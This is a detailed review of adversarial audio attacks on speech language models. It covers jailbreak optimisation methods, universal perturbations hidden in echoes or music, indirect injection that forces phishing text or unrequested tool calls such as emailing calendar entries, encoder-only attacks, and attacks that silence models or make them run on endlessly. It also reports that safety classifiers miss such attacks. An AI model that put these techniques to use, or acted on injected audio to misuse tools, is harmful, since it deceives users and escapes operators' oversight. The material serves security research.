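| LLaMA-Omni | 95% lenient, 49% strict | 100% lenient, 34% strict | 100% lenient, 71% strict |

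The older method eliminated all refusals on Qwen3-Omni, but fewer than half of the answers did what the request asked. LLaMA-Omni rarely refuses even without an attack, and the older method lowered its strict score from 49% with the unmodified recording to 34%.

The explanation probably lies in the target response, which fixes only the opening words. After them, nothing in the optimisation controls what the model writes. It may stop, stay vague or drift to another subject. The newer method makes three changes:

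- It copies the opening from the way each model answers harmless requests, much as AdvWave does.
- It adds a penalty for ending the reply straight after the opening.
- It keeps optimising until the tokens of the opening have an average probability of at least 0.9.

Lowering that last threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 per token cut the judge's rate for Qwen3-Omni from 87% to 32%, although 92% of responses still avoided a refusal phrase. An attack can therefore suppress refusals without reliably making the model comply. For a ten-token opening, a probability of 0.9 per token gives the whole opening a probability of about 35%, while 0.7 per token gives less than 3%.

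The stronger attack also used louder perturbations. In the version that altered only parts of the recording, they averaged 21 to 22 decibels, with roughly 10,000 times the relative energy of those in SpeechGuard. This may be because newer models are harder to attack or because the stricter stopping rule requires louder perturbations, but no one has separated the two effects.

Attackers can also use a whole answer as the target. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) does this with an attack called WhisperInject. A person hears a harmless question, such as "How's the weather today?", but the model gives an unrelated, harmful answer. To find that answer, the attacker perturbs a spoken version of a harmful request and samples several answers from the model. A judge scores them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the attacker adjusts the perturbation towards higher-scoring answers and keeps the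 best one. The attacker then perturbs the weather question, with that entire answer as the target response.

The attack succeeded more often when the target answer was in the model's own words. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, it succeeded for 87% of 23 requests with an answer from the model itself and for 65% with an answer from a different, uncensored model. On Phi-4-Multimodal, the figures were 70% and 17%. This is probably because the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own phrasing, so the perturbation has to raise it less. But the two kinds of answer may also have differed in length, which the experiment didn't control for.

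The attacker already has the harmful text before perturbing the weather question, so this step gives nothing to a user who wants information. It is useful when someone monitors the recordings, because they hear only a remark about the weather. In a blind test, five listeners identified the phrase in all 66 clips. However, the test used only two phrases, which listeners may have learned, and the perturbations were loud enough to cause noticeable distortion.

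WhisperInject also shows that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over 100 requests and five models, the rate was 46% with StrongREJECT, 59% with a classifier from JailbreakEval and 75% with Llama Guard. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the same responses scored 34% with StrongREJECT and 73% with each of the other two. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether it avoids refusing, whereas Llama Guard only classifies it as safe or unsafe. A vague paragraph on a forbidden subject can therefore fail under StrongREJECT but be classified as unsafe by Llama Guard.

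### One perturbation for many requests

WhisperInject needs a new optimisation for every request, which takes about 10 to 15 minutes on a data-centre chip. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) looked for recordings that work with any request. They attacked SALMONN, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts a typed prompt alongside the audio.

They left the typed prompt empty during the optimisation and replaced the single target response with 66 derogatory sentences, t₁ to t₆₆:

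L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x) + … + log p(t₆₆ | x)]

This loss doesn't include a request, so the recording x can't be tailored to the wording of one. The only way to lower the loss is to make the model more inclined to produce hateful language in general. Gupta and colleagues then combined the recordings with typed requests that SALMONN normally refuses. The best recording succeeded on 65% of requests for hatred against the groups that the 66 sentences attack. Recordings also worked on other kinds of forbidden request, including ones about violence and illegal acts. SALMONN still answered ordinary reasoning questions about as well as before.

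The 65% is the best result from 178 experiments. Gupta and colleagues tried to hide the change by limiting its size, confining it to certain frequencies or fitting it into a short snippet. The best hidden attack reached 55%, but the three approaches averaged only 14% to 18%. Random noise reached 8%, so a typical hidden attack was about twice as effective as noise.

They could also make a perturbation that worked with different recordings. They optimised a one-second burst of sound prepended to four recordings, then tested it on a fifth. It succeeded 20% to 37% of the time, depending on which recording they held out. A burst optimised on all five recordings succeeded 40% of the time when played alone.

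To see how the model might interpret the altered recordings, Gupta and colleagues transcribed them with Whisper, whose encoder supplies part of SALMONN's input. With no limit on the perturbation, Whisper transcribed a piece of music as phrases such as "I'm a bigot man!" It transcribed a recording of the question "What is the highest mountain in the world?" as "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." People heard no such words in the noise. Many of the transcripts were in the first person, as if the recording had given the model a hateful character to play, and attack success tended to peak when the transcript was nastiest.

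With quieter perturbations, Whisper's transcripts stayed correct, and the attacks still succeeded 7% to 40% of the time. Hidden words may help the attack but aren't necessary, so a filter that checks transcripts for abuse would miss the quieter versions.

The hateful character of the transcripts may mean less than it seems to, because the targets were themselves insults, and a language model that has just received an insult is more likely to produce another. An attack that aims for "Sure, here is" might lead to quite different transcripts. Whisper also outputs words when the audio contains none. It transcribed a silent recording as "you" and continued to do so through 1,000 rounds of optimisation.

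### Perturbing text and sound together

Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, also type the request and supply a separate recording, such as music or part of an audiobook. Their attack, JAMA, perturbs the recording and adds a string of text tokens after the request. At each step, the attacker adjusts the recording, then searches for better text tokens using the altered recording. The loss is an average over eight requests, and the researchers tested the result on 480 others. They repeated this with five random starts on four models.

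The text-only attack worked well on two of the models. With 16 added tokens, it succeeded on 59% of requests for Qwen2.5-Omni and 91% for Qwen2-Audio, as judged by Llama Guard. The audio-only attack was consistently weaker. The two attacks faced different constraints, so this may not contradict the idea that continuous inputs are easier to attack. The audio perturbation had to be very quiet, while the added text didn't have to look natural. The recording had to work for hundreds of different requests and, unlike those in SpeechGuard, didn't contain the request itself. Krishnan and colleagues also suspect that the speech encoder dampens the perturbation. Whether a model is more vulnerable through text or audio seems to depend on what changes the attacker can make to each.

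Combined text and audio attacks succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as either type alone. A twentyfold increase is possible only when the initial success rate is 5% or less, so the larger factor can overstate the practical difference. Adding 64 text tokens jailbroke Gemma 3n on only 3% of requests, and audio alone had only a weak effect, but some combinations of the two worked, mainly those based on music. Testing text and audio separately would therefore have made Gemma 3n appear fairly robust.

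Krishnan and colleagues noticed that when text and audio were optimised together, the text had most of its effect early on, so they tried finishing the text before adding any audio. This took a sixth to a quarter of the computing time. The success rate was about 10% lower on average, but the gap shrank when the text and the recording were long.

### Which moments of a recording matter

Both SpeechGuard and "I am bad" can change every reading of the waveform. The method in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* changes only the stretches of sound where the gradient is largest. If g is the slope at a reading and η is the step size, a plain gradient step lowers the loss, to a first approximation, by

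η × (sum of g² over all the readings that the step changes)

Each stretch of the recording contributes to the attack's progress in proportion to its share of the gradient's energy, which is the sum of g². On Qwen3-Omni, the highest-energy stretch out of about 60 held 23% of the energy on average, the top five held 74%, and the top ten held 92%. An attacker who changes only a quarter of the recording in a given step should therefore lose very little progress.

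The attack results support this. When each step changed a quarter of the stretches, the strict success rate on Qwen3-Omni was 86%, compared with 87% when each step changed the whole recording, and the attack needed only 26% more steps. The rate fell to 67% with a tenth of the stretches, and was still 38% with a twentieth, or about three stretches.

Another experiment in the same study is evidence against the idea that each recording has a few weak spots. The researchers first optimised a perturbation over the whole recording, then erased it everywhere except in the quarter of stretches with the most gradient energy. The strict success rate on Qwen3-Omni dropped to 1%. The gradient shows where a small further change would help most, given the changes already made, so a stretch with little gradient energy may still contain changes the attack needs. The sparse method chooses its stretches again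 after every step, so its finished perturbation can cover more than a quarter of the recording.

The lay summary of *Sparse Tokens Suffice* suggests that defences could concentrate on the parts of the sound most responsible for unsafe behaviour. This would work only if the same parts remained most responsible even when an attacker knew which ones were protected.

### Success and intelligibility

Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, divide the sound by frequency instead of time. Their attack has a further aim, which is to leave ordinary speech usable, because a model that suddenly mishears everyone would give the attack away. They split the sound into 128 frequency bands and compute two gradients for each. One measures how strongly the band affects the loss for an agreeable opening, and the other how strongly it affects a speech recogniser's loss for the correct transcript. Each band's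 score is

score = jailbreak gradient ÷ transcription gradient

so a high-scoring band can move the model towards agreement without doing much harm to the words. The attack uses the 48 best bands and applies one perturbation to every recording. It works on the spectrogram, the chart of energy by time and frequency that the system computes from the waveform. An attacker who can only supply sound would still have to find a waveform that produces the altered chart.

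Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 104 spoken requests with Llama Guard as judge, and measured the word error rate on separate, harmless speech. On Qwen2-Audio they compared several variants:

| Perturbation | Jailbreak success | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 3.0% |
| Random noise | 21% | 3.3% |
| Optimised, 48 random bands | 83% | 4.1% |
| Optimised, 48 best bands | 92% | 3.6% |
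| Optimised, all 128 bands | 79% | 13.7% |

In the last row, the optimiser surprisingly did worse with all 128 bands than with 48. A perturbation that may use all 128 could leave 80 of them unchanged, so the best possible one can't be worse than the best with 48. The optimiser probably missed it because its loss puts so much weight on the opening words. In one failed attack, the model received a request for a computer script and produced the target opening, agreeing to help, but then explained how to write a script for a short film. A jailbreak has to keep the request intelligible to the model, so up to a point the attacker benefits from clear speech, as a listener does.

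Leaving some bands unchanged seems to matter more than choosing the right ones to alter. Attacks on 48 random bands succeeded in 86 of 104 cases, and careful selection added ten more. But on Qwen2.5-Omni, using fewer bands made the attack less effective, so Wang and colleagues used all 128, and the word error rate rose from 6% to 16%. Their average success rate of 88% over four models includes this one, which they attacked without band selection.

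Other studies have also found that giving an attack more freedom can weaken it. For two of Gupta and colleagues' ways of hiding a perturbation, the strictest limit gave the strongest result. WhisperInject succeeded on 87% of requests at its lowest loudness limit and 65% at the next lowest. Like the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested, these optimisers probably miss solutions, so the success rate may understate a model's vulnerability.

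### Jailbreaks without gradients

Many audio jailbreaks don't use gradients. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a method that only rewrites the prompt averaged 90% success across the four models, slightly more than their optimised attack. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, wrapped requests in a story and had a speech generator perform it in styles such as commanding or soothing. On one set of requests, the best style raised success on GPT-4o Realtime from 44% for the typed story to 58%, though success on Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 99% to 85%. Krishnan and colleagues cite work in which accents, pitch and background noise also increase jailbreaks. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, search for effective distortions by trial and error, using a statistical model to choose which to try next. Repeated attempts also help. In *ARENA* (2026), generating 16 versions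 of a background sound instead of one, and stopping at the first unsafe response, raised success on Qwen2-Audio from 59% to 96%. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) separates optimised signals from ordinary audio edits. A successful jailbreak shows that gradients helped only to the extent that the attack beats these simpler methods or works where they fail. Jailbreaks of Qwen3-Omni come closer to meeting that standard than those of LLaMA-Omni, because Qwen3-Omni complied with none of the requests when a synthetic voice read them out, while LLaMA-Omni complied with half.

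### Which requests, voices and models?

Many of the newer results use requests from the same list, AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful instructions. WhisperInject used 23 of them, *Sparse Tokens Suffice* used 50, Wang and colleagues used 104 for testing, and Krishnan and colleagues used 480. With 23 requests, a success rate of 87% means 20 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 95%. The drop to 65% at the higher loudness limit is a difference of five requests, so it could be chance.

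AdvBench may also be easier than other lists of harmful requests. WhisperInject's average under StrongREJECT was 71% on AdvBench and 46% on JailbreakBench. The score for the method in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* fell from 87% to 77% on Qwen3-Omni when the researchers switched to 200 HarmBench requests, although it rose slightly on LLaMA-Omni.

Only SpeechGuard used people's voices for the harmful requests. WhisperInject, *Sparse Tokens Suffice* and Wang and colleagues used synthetic speech, while Gupta and colleagues and Krishnan and colleagues typed the requests. Synthetic speech is cleaner and more regular than ordinary talk. On Qwen3-Omni, the average success rate was 85% across six further synthetic voices with different accents and emotions, so the particular voice doesn't seem to matter much there. That result doesn't cover hesitations, overlapping speakers or poor microphones. SpeechGuard's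 success rates of 93% to 97% with human readers suggest that the attacks also work on human speech, but the models were the Amazon team's own, and no one else has tested them.

The models are also fairly small. Most have between 2 and 10 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen3-Omni, has 30 billion. Once the attack was good enough, Qwen3-Omni was at least as easy to break as the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni. This gives no sign that size protects a model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Only OpenAI and Google can run the same test on GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live, because the weights are not public.

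## Can a third party take control through sound the user plays?

A third party can use one altered recording to make most open end-to-end models give a chosen response, even without knowing what the user will ask. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the recording. Almost all the evidence in this section comes from sound files fed directly into open models.

### What the attacker doesn't know

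A third party has to keep the change to the recording quiet and make it work with whatever the user asks. A user who receives an altered recording of a meeting may type or speak a request for a summary, a translation or a list of the speakers. The request affects the probabilities of the model's next words, so a perturbation that works with one request may fail with another.

Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack paper describes several ways such a recording can reach a model. A user may upload a video or music from the internet. An attacker taking part in an online meeting with an AI assistant can send the sound through their own audio. Some agents also fetch media from web pages and messages on their own, possibly with nobody listening.

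### The first demonstration

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that this kind of attack was possible. Its audio examples used PandaGPT, an open chatbot that accepts sound as well as text.

Two simpler ideas failed. Adding a spoken instruction to the recording did nothing, because PandaGPT didn't follow voice commands. The other idea was to alter the sound until its features matched the embedding of a written instruction. But the audio encoder and the text embeddings come from different models, and no sound produces features close enough to the text embedding. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole recording into a vector the size of one text token's embedding, which leaves little room for a sentence.

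Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded by optimising the sound to produce a chosen response, as in a jailbreak. One altered recording made PandaGPT answer the question "Can you describe this sound?" with a phishing message. In another example, the target response was a promise to follow an instruction to mention Italy. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the promise became part of the input for every later answer, and the model followed the instruction. They call this dialog poisoning. The sound only has to work once, and the model can still answer questions about what is in the recording.

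These were proofs of concept, with a handful of examples and no success rates. The perturbations had no size limit, and the user could read the planted instruction in the chatbot's first answer. The opening question was also easy to predict. Bagdasaryan and colleagues left it to later research to hide the perturbations and to make ones that work with any recording.

### Training on many requests

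AudioHijack deals with the unknown request by training on many possible ones. If x is the recording, y the target response and c₁ to cₙ are sample requests, the attacker minimises the average loss

L(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(y | x, c₁) + log p(y | x, c₂) + … + log p(y | x, cₙ)]

A change that makes "Your timer is cancelled" more likely after any request lowers every term in this average, while one that helps only when the user asks for a summary barely lowers it. Chen and colleagues trained each 15-second AudioHijack recording on 100 typed or spoken requests and tested it on 100 others.

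They measured this on one model, Voxtral-Mini. Recordings fitted to a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of unseen requests, depending on the misbehaviour, compared with more than 77% for recordings fitted to many requests. The attacker doesn't need many training requests, since the success rate was still above 85% with 50 and at least 64% with 20.

AudioHijack also acts on the model's attention. To produce each token, a language model weighs all the earlier tokens in its input, and these attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the user's request is unavailable to the recording. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, the request had drawn attention away from the altered audio. They therefore added a penalty:

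attention penalty = max(κ − W, 0)

Here W is the share of attention that goes to the recording while the model produces the target response, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads. The penalty is zero once W reaches the threshold κ, so raising W further does not reduce the penalty.

The penalty raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings fitted to one request, but by only 1 to 14 points for those fitted to many. Training on many requests therefore seems to account for most of the success. This training also draws the model's attention to the recording, since W rose during training even without the penalty.

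### Hiding the change in an echo

Most of the attacks described so far add a perturbation to the waveform. AudioHijack instead passes the recording through a filter that resembles the echo of a room. When someone speaks in a stairwell, a listener hears the voice directly and then hears weaker copies that have bounced off the walls. In numbers, each reading of the new waveform is a weighted sum of the current reading and earlier ones:

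new reading at time t = k₀xₜ + k₁xₜ₋₁ + k₂xₜ₋₂ + …

The weights k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on describe the room. In a real room, these weights stay much the same throughout a recording, but AudioHijack cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and uses the gradient to adjust the weights for each piece separately. The weights start from a measurement of a real room, and the loss penalizes differences from how the recording would sound with that room's ordinary echo. The method also smooths the joins between pieces and restores the original loudness.

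An echo is easier to hide than added noise partly because it follows the sound. It is a weighted sum of the audio's own readings, which are all zero in a silent passage, so only the fading tail of earlier sound remains there. Added noise can leave a hiss in the same passage.

For speech, Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 29 decibels with the echo method. Adding a perturbation instead gave 22 decibels when the loss penalised the perturbation's energy, and 10 decibels when the only restriction was a fixed limit on each reading. On a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the echo method scored 3.2 and the better of the other two scored 2.2.

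The comparison somewhat favors the echo method. Chen and colleagues measured its changes against a copy of the recording that already had ordinary room echo, so the 29 decibels leave out the echo itself. Someone hearing the recording for the first time may well attribute the echo to a poorly placed microphone, but they ran no listening test to show how many people would notice something odd.

### Which responses the attacker could force

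Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | Example of a target response |
|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | "The audio is empty" |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that" |
| Disinformation | A "fun fact" that ice cream improves memory |
| Phishing | News of a prize, with a link to claim it |
| Persona control | A promise to talk like a pirate from now on |
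| Tool misuse | A web search, a file download or an email that the user didn't ask for |

Average success on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%. The lowest and highest averages both came from tests of tool misuse, which could be run on only three of the models. The averages for the other five kinds of misbehaviour fell in between.

The tests of those five kinds used 130 recordings, one for each pairing of a model with one of ten target responses. The results are strong evidence that a single recording can work with many requests, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker who starts from an arbitrary recording would produce one that works.

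The length of the user's request had little effect on the success rate, although success fell slightly for requests of more than 100 tokens and varied more when the user spoke than when they typed. The length of the recording mattered more, because a shorter recording gives the attacker fewer readings to change. On Voxtral-Mini, success was at least 75% for every misbehaviour with a ten-second recording and at least 63% with a 7.5-second recording.

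Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a higher randomness setting makes unlikely tokens more common. When Chen and colleagues raised Voxtral-Mini's setting from the default 0.7 to 1.3, the attack's success rate fell below 60% only for tool misuse. Tool calls are more fragile because one wrong character can make them invalid, whereas a pirate-style greeting can be worded in many ways.

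### From words to actions

A language model uses a tool by writing a short block of text in a fixed format, which the application then executes. An attacker who can make the model write chosen words can therefore use its tools without breaking into the application.

Chen and colleagues gave three models tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. They tried two kinds of target response. One was the complete tool call in its final format. The other was an ordinary sentence agreeing to the action, followed by the opening bracket of a call, which left the model to write the rest. The table gives the share of attempts in which the action ran with the right details, as a range where the two kinds of target gave different results.

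| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| List calendar entries, then email them | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ready-made call generally worked better than the sentence. For downloads, it averaged 93% across the three models, compared with 84% for the sentence. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models readily continue structured output because developers trained them heavily to produce it, and that they follow tool instructions in ordinary language less reliably.

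The calendar attack has to use a sentence, because the attacker doesn't know what is in the calendar and can't write the email in advance. The model must list the entries first and then put them into a message. On Voxtral-Mini, the target words appeared in 89% of attempts, but both actions ran in only 59%, mostly because the model asked the user to confirm before sending the email. No one had designed these requests as a defence against altered sound, but they blocked more attacks than anything else in the tool tests. A user who expects an email might still agree.

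An attacker doesn't always need a gradient to make an agent misuse its tools. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played disguised spoken commands over the user's own speech, without access to the model's weights. They whispered some commands, distorted or sped up others, and put phrases such as "Task updated" in front. They tested 11 agents in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools, and the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' spoken instruction had failed on PandaGPT in 2023, so this cruder attack has become possible because models have improved at following speech. Against agents that follow spoken commands, a gradient may be most useful for hiding the command or placing it in a recording that the user will listen to closely.

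### Longer recordings

Altering a short passage works less often in a longer recording. Chen and colleagues changed 15 seconds of clips from company earnings calls to try to make Gemma-3n respond that it couldn't hear the audio. The success rate fell from 97% for one-minute clips, where the altered part made up a quarter of the audio, to 76% for five-minute clips and 58% for ten-minute clips, where it made up 2.5%.

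Altering 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip raised success back to 89%. A long recording is therefore poor protection against someone who can edit the whole file. It may protect better against a meeting participant, who can alter only the sound they contribute. The optimisation in this experiment also ran on the complete clip, which a participant in a live meeting would not have, because they cannot know what the others will say.

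The experiment covered one misbehaviour in one model, the smallest of the 13. The clips were no longer than ten minutes because the two graphics chips ran short of memory, so the success rate for an hour-long meeting is unknown. Computing a recording took 32 minutes for the shortest clips and 107 for the longest, which would probably not deter an attacker.

### A sound after the user has spoken

AUDIOJAILBREAK's weak adversary adds a sound after the user has spoken, rather than altering a recording the user supplies. Chen and colleagues chose this timing because a user who hears noise over their own voice may stop and start again. Waiting also means the sound doesn't have to line up with particular words.

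The training resembles AudioHijack's. At each step, the attacker picks five everyday requests, appends the sound to each, and adjusts the sound to lower the average loss for the target response. A random pause of up to a tenth of a second before the sound makes its exact timing less important. The sound can start as music, a noise such as rain, a harmless spoken question, or a spoken order to ignore the user, which the attacker may speed up until people can't follow it.

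Chen and colleagues tested eight models with continuous features on 50 ordinary questions. The main target response was a rude refusal containing a swear word, so the user lost the answer to a harmless question. They call the attack a jailbreak, although this response contained no dangerous information.

When the attacker trained the sound on the same question the user asked, the models gave the rude refusal nearly every time. A third party would rarely know the question, so the tests on unseen questions are more informative. In those tests, which used only Qwen-Audio, a sound trained on multiple questions succeeded at least 76% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained the sound on a single question, success on other questions dropped to almost zero. AudioHijack found a smaller drop on Voxtral-Mini, but the two experiments used different models and targets. Both indicate that an attacker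 has to train on several requests.

In AUDIOJAILBREAK's tests with a known question, half a second of altered music, noise or innocent speech succeeded every time, while AudioHijack needed about ten seconds to work well. AUDIOJAILBREAK's task was easier in these tests because the attacker knew the question and could change the sound without limit.

Without such a limit, the user can plainly hear the sound, and only its purpose is hidden. In a survey, 30 people judged 90% of altered sound effects and pieces of music to contain no instruction. A user would still hear an odd burst of noise after speaking and then get an insult instead of an answer. This counts as stealthy only if the attacker doesn't mind being noticed afterwards.

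### Silence and endless speech

Some attacks aim only to make a system useless or expensive to run. The simplest way is to control when the response ends. A language model stops its answer by producing a special end token, and the attacker can raise or lower this token's probability.

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for a short sound that, placed before any speech, makes the model output its end token first, so that the response is empty. (This Cambridge group is not the one that searched for audio tokens on SpeechGPT.) Each AudioHijack recording works with many requests but is a separate piece of audio, whereas here one sound had to work in front of many different recordings. A 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on nearly all the test speech, while a 0.64-second sound never did.

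On IBM's Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second sound produced an empty response 98.5% of the time when the model took the most probable token at each step, and 46% of the time when it compared several possible continuations before choosing. An empty response scores well if only the first token is considered, but a longer search can find a full sentence that scores better overall. Ma and colleagues also trained sounds to make a model carry out a different task from the one in its written instructions, and others to silence it only for speakers of a particular gender or language, so an operator who tested such a sound on other voices would see nothing unusual.

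Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, pushed the probability of the end token down. If pₜ is the probability that the response ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended before, the expected length is

E[length] = Σₜ t × pₜ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ₋₁)

Each term is a possible response length multiplied by the probability that the response stops at exactly that length. The attacker increases the formula's value, which changes smoothly, because the actual length changes only in whole tokens and has no useful gradient.

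If a model had a 1 in 200 chance of ending its response at every step, its responses would average 200 tokens, and fewer than 1 in 100 would pass 1,024. For 87% to pass 1,024, the attack would have to reduce that chance to about 1 in 7,000. In a real model the chance varies from step to step, so the attack gives more weight to later steps, where the model is more likely to stop.

Cheng and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens to save computing time and counted an attack as successful if it reached the cap:

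| Model | Reached the cap | Average length, original recording | Average length, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 87% | 198 tokens | 942 tokens |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84% | 214 tokens | 920 tokens |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 187 tokens | 913 tokens |

Random noise never reached the cap. The perturbations were tiny, moving each reading by at most 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three steps in an ordinary 16-bit file. The attack's success came mostly from lowering the end token's probability. Without that part of the loss, success on one of the models fell from 84% to 12%.

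The wording of the responses stayed close to that of the normal answer, and most of the extra tokens were silence between scattered fragments of speech. A user would hear long pauses, and the operator would pay for four to five times as many tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that peak memory rose by only 8% to 21% on the first two models. They didn't measure the time taken, which probably matters more to a busy service. The experiment can't show how much longer the responses would have run without the cap.

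This attack is less suited to a third party than AudioHijack. Cheng and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each recording, with access to the model's weights, and didn't try to make one sound work for many users. The attack is better suited to a customer who sends altered speech to a service to waste its resources, which would harm the operator and everyone else waiting for an answer.

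### Why safety training doesn't cover these attacks

Like the cancelled timer, most of the target responses in this section would look acceptable on their own. "I can't help with that" is the correct answer to a dangerous request, and safety training makes such sentences more likely. Emailing a list of calendar entries is a normal task for an assistant. Refusal training isn't meant to prevent false statements about ice cream.

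To recognise the attack, the model would have to compare its response with what the user wanted, and treat the recording as material to work on, not as instructions to follow. That is difficult in an end-to-end model because a spoken request and a recording can arrive in the same form and in the same sequence, with nothing in the features to show which is the user's voice and which is a stranger's file.

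Content filters also fail to detect these attacks. Chen and colleagues gave the rude refusals from AUDIOJAILBREAK to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which flagged none of them. The only sign of an attack was a swear word, which a polite refusal wouldn't contain. In the AudioHijack work, models that checked their own responses for signs of an attack also almost never caught the refusals or the claims that the audio was empty.

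It is less clear how much the gap in safety training contributes to the high success rates. On LLaMA-Omni, AUDIOJAILBREAK's attack after a harmless question always succeeded, while its jailbreaks succeeded on at most 64% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: safety training rarely includes anything like a forced refusal after an innocent question, and forcing one fixed phrase is easier than obtaining a whole harmful answer that fits the request.

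Their other tests on Qwen-Audio point towards the second explanation. They replaced the rude refusal with phrases that safety training should discourage, including insults, false medical claims and encouragement of violence. Success rates were 89% to 98% for these phrases and 100% for the refusal. If safety training were the main obstacle, the harmful phrases should have been much harder to force. However, Qwen-Audio may have had little safety training, and these sounds also contained a sped-up spoken order to say the phrase.

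Training a model to ignore instructions in recordings might stop spoken commands like those of Liu and colleagues, but it may not stop AudioHijack. AudioHijack's perturbation directly raises the probability of the target words, so the recording doesn't need to contain an instruction that the model could recognise and ignore. If the target words are a tool call, the application will carry it out.

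## Do the attacks work without the full model, or through a loudspeaker?

An attacker who has only the audio encoder can still make a model transcribe ordinary speech as a phrase they choose. Attacks through a loudspeaker can work when the attacker has the whole model. Adversarial audio computed on one model works much less often on an unrelated one. In trials on commercial services, it worked best when the attacker had a near-identical copy of the service's model.

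### With only the audio encoder

Developers often attach a published audio encoder, such as Whisper's, to a language model that they keep private. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper tested what an attacker can do with the encoder alone (*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, 2025). They call their method a universal latent-space attack, where "latent space" means the encoder's features.

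The attacker chooses a phrase, such as "Unlock the door", and has a speech generator read it aloud. Running that recording through the encoder gives a sequence of target features, H. The attacker then looks for a single perturbation δ that gives any other recording x nearly the same features:

L(δ) = average over many recordings x of (1/T) × Σₜ [1 − cos(E(x + δ)ₜ, Hₜ)]

Here E is the encoder, T is the number of short stretches of sound, and cos is the cosine similarity between the altered recording's features and the target's in one stretch. The loss is zero when the two sets of features point in the same direction in every stretch. The formula doesn't involve the language model. If the match is close enough, the language model receives almost the same input as it would if someone had said "Unlock the door".

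Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to match a sound's features to a written instruction. Ziv and colleagues match them to a recording of the phrase instead, so a perfect match exists: the recording itself. They had to find out whether a limited perturbation added to other people's speech could come close enough.

They tested this on Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper-large-v3's encoder. They computed one perturbation per phrase and added it to 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections. The table shows how often the model's transcript matched the phrase exactly, apart from punctuation and capitals.

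| Target phrase | Audiobook readings | Phone-quality speech, three English accents | One-second spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 79% | 78% | 61% |
| "Unlock the door" | 95% | 98% | 86% |
| "I will delete your data" | 89% | 92% | 94% |

For "Hey Qwen", the count includes spellings such as "quin". Random noise under the same size limit never produced any of the phrases.

Leaving out the language model also halved the graphics memory the attack needed and made it run 3.7 times as fast as an attack through the whole model. At the measured speed, the 30,000 steps for one phrase would take about an hour. Ziv and colleagues compared only the memory use and speed of the two methods, so it is unclear whether the attack succeeds less often without the language model.

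A transcript that reads "Unlock the door" doesn't show that the model would treat the words as the user's command or call a tool to carry it out. The method also controls only what the model receives, whereas a jailbreak targets the response directly. If a model refuses a request spoken aloud, there is no obvious reason for it to comply when a perturbation imitates the same words.

The perturbation may not be very quiet, either. Ziv and colleagues call it imperceptible based on spectrograms, without a listening test. They allowed each amplitude reading to change by up to 0.02. For speech with typical readings of 0.09, a perturbation at that limit throughout would have a signal-to-perturbation ratio of only about 13 decibels.

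### Why a shared encoder could be a common weakness

A speech-capable language model receives all sound through an audio encoder. If several products use the same encoder, a perturbation that makes it produce the features of "Unlock the door" could affect all of them, even if their language models and safety training differ. Whisper's encoder is an obvious candidate for such an attack because Qwen2-Audio uses it and SALMONN gets part of its input from it.

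Ziv and colleagues argue that this makes shared encoders a serious risk, but they tested only one model. A developer who trains the encoder further would change its features, which might make the attack fail. The network between the encoder and the language model also differs from product to product. These differences should matter less if the attack audio's features closely match those of real speech, because every such network has to handle real speech.

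Knowing only the language model seems to be less useful. In preliminary tests for AUDIOJAILBREAK, Chen and colleagues had a speech generator read five text jailbreaks aloud. They had optimised one of the five on the language model inside each system. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 43% of the time as text but only 9% as speech to end-to-end models. Optimised text often contains punctuation and non-words that a speech generator can't pronounce. The jailbreaks written by hand were often too long for some encoders, which accept no more than 30 seconds of sound.

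### With a close relative of the model

SpeechGuard (Peri et al., 2024) computed perturbations on each of four models and tested the same audio files on the others. Only 0% to 19.5% of the attacks transferred, even though the models had the same audio encoder and similar training. On the model used to compute them, 93% to 97% of the attacks succeeded.

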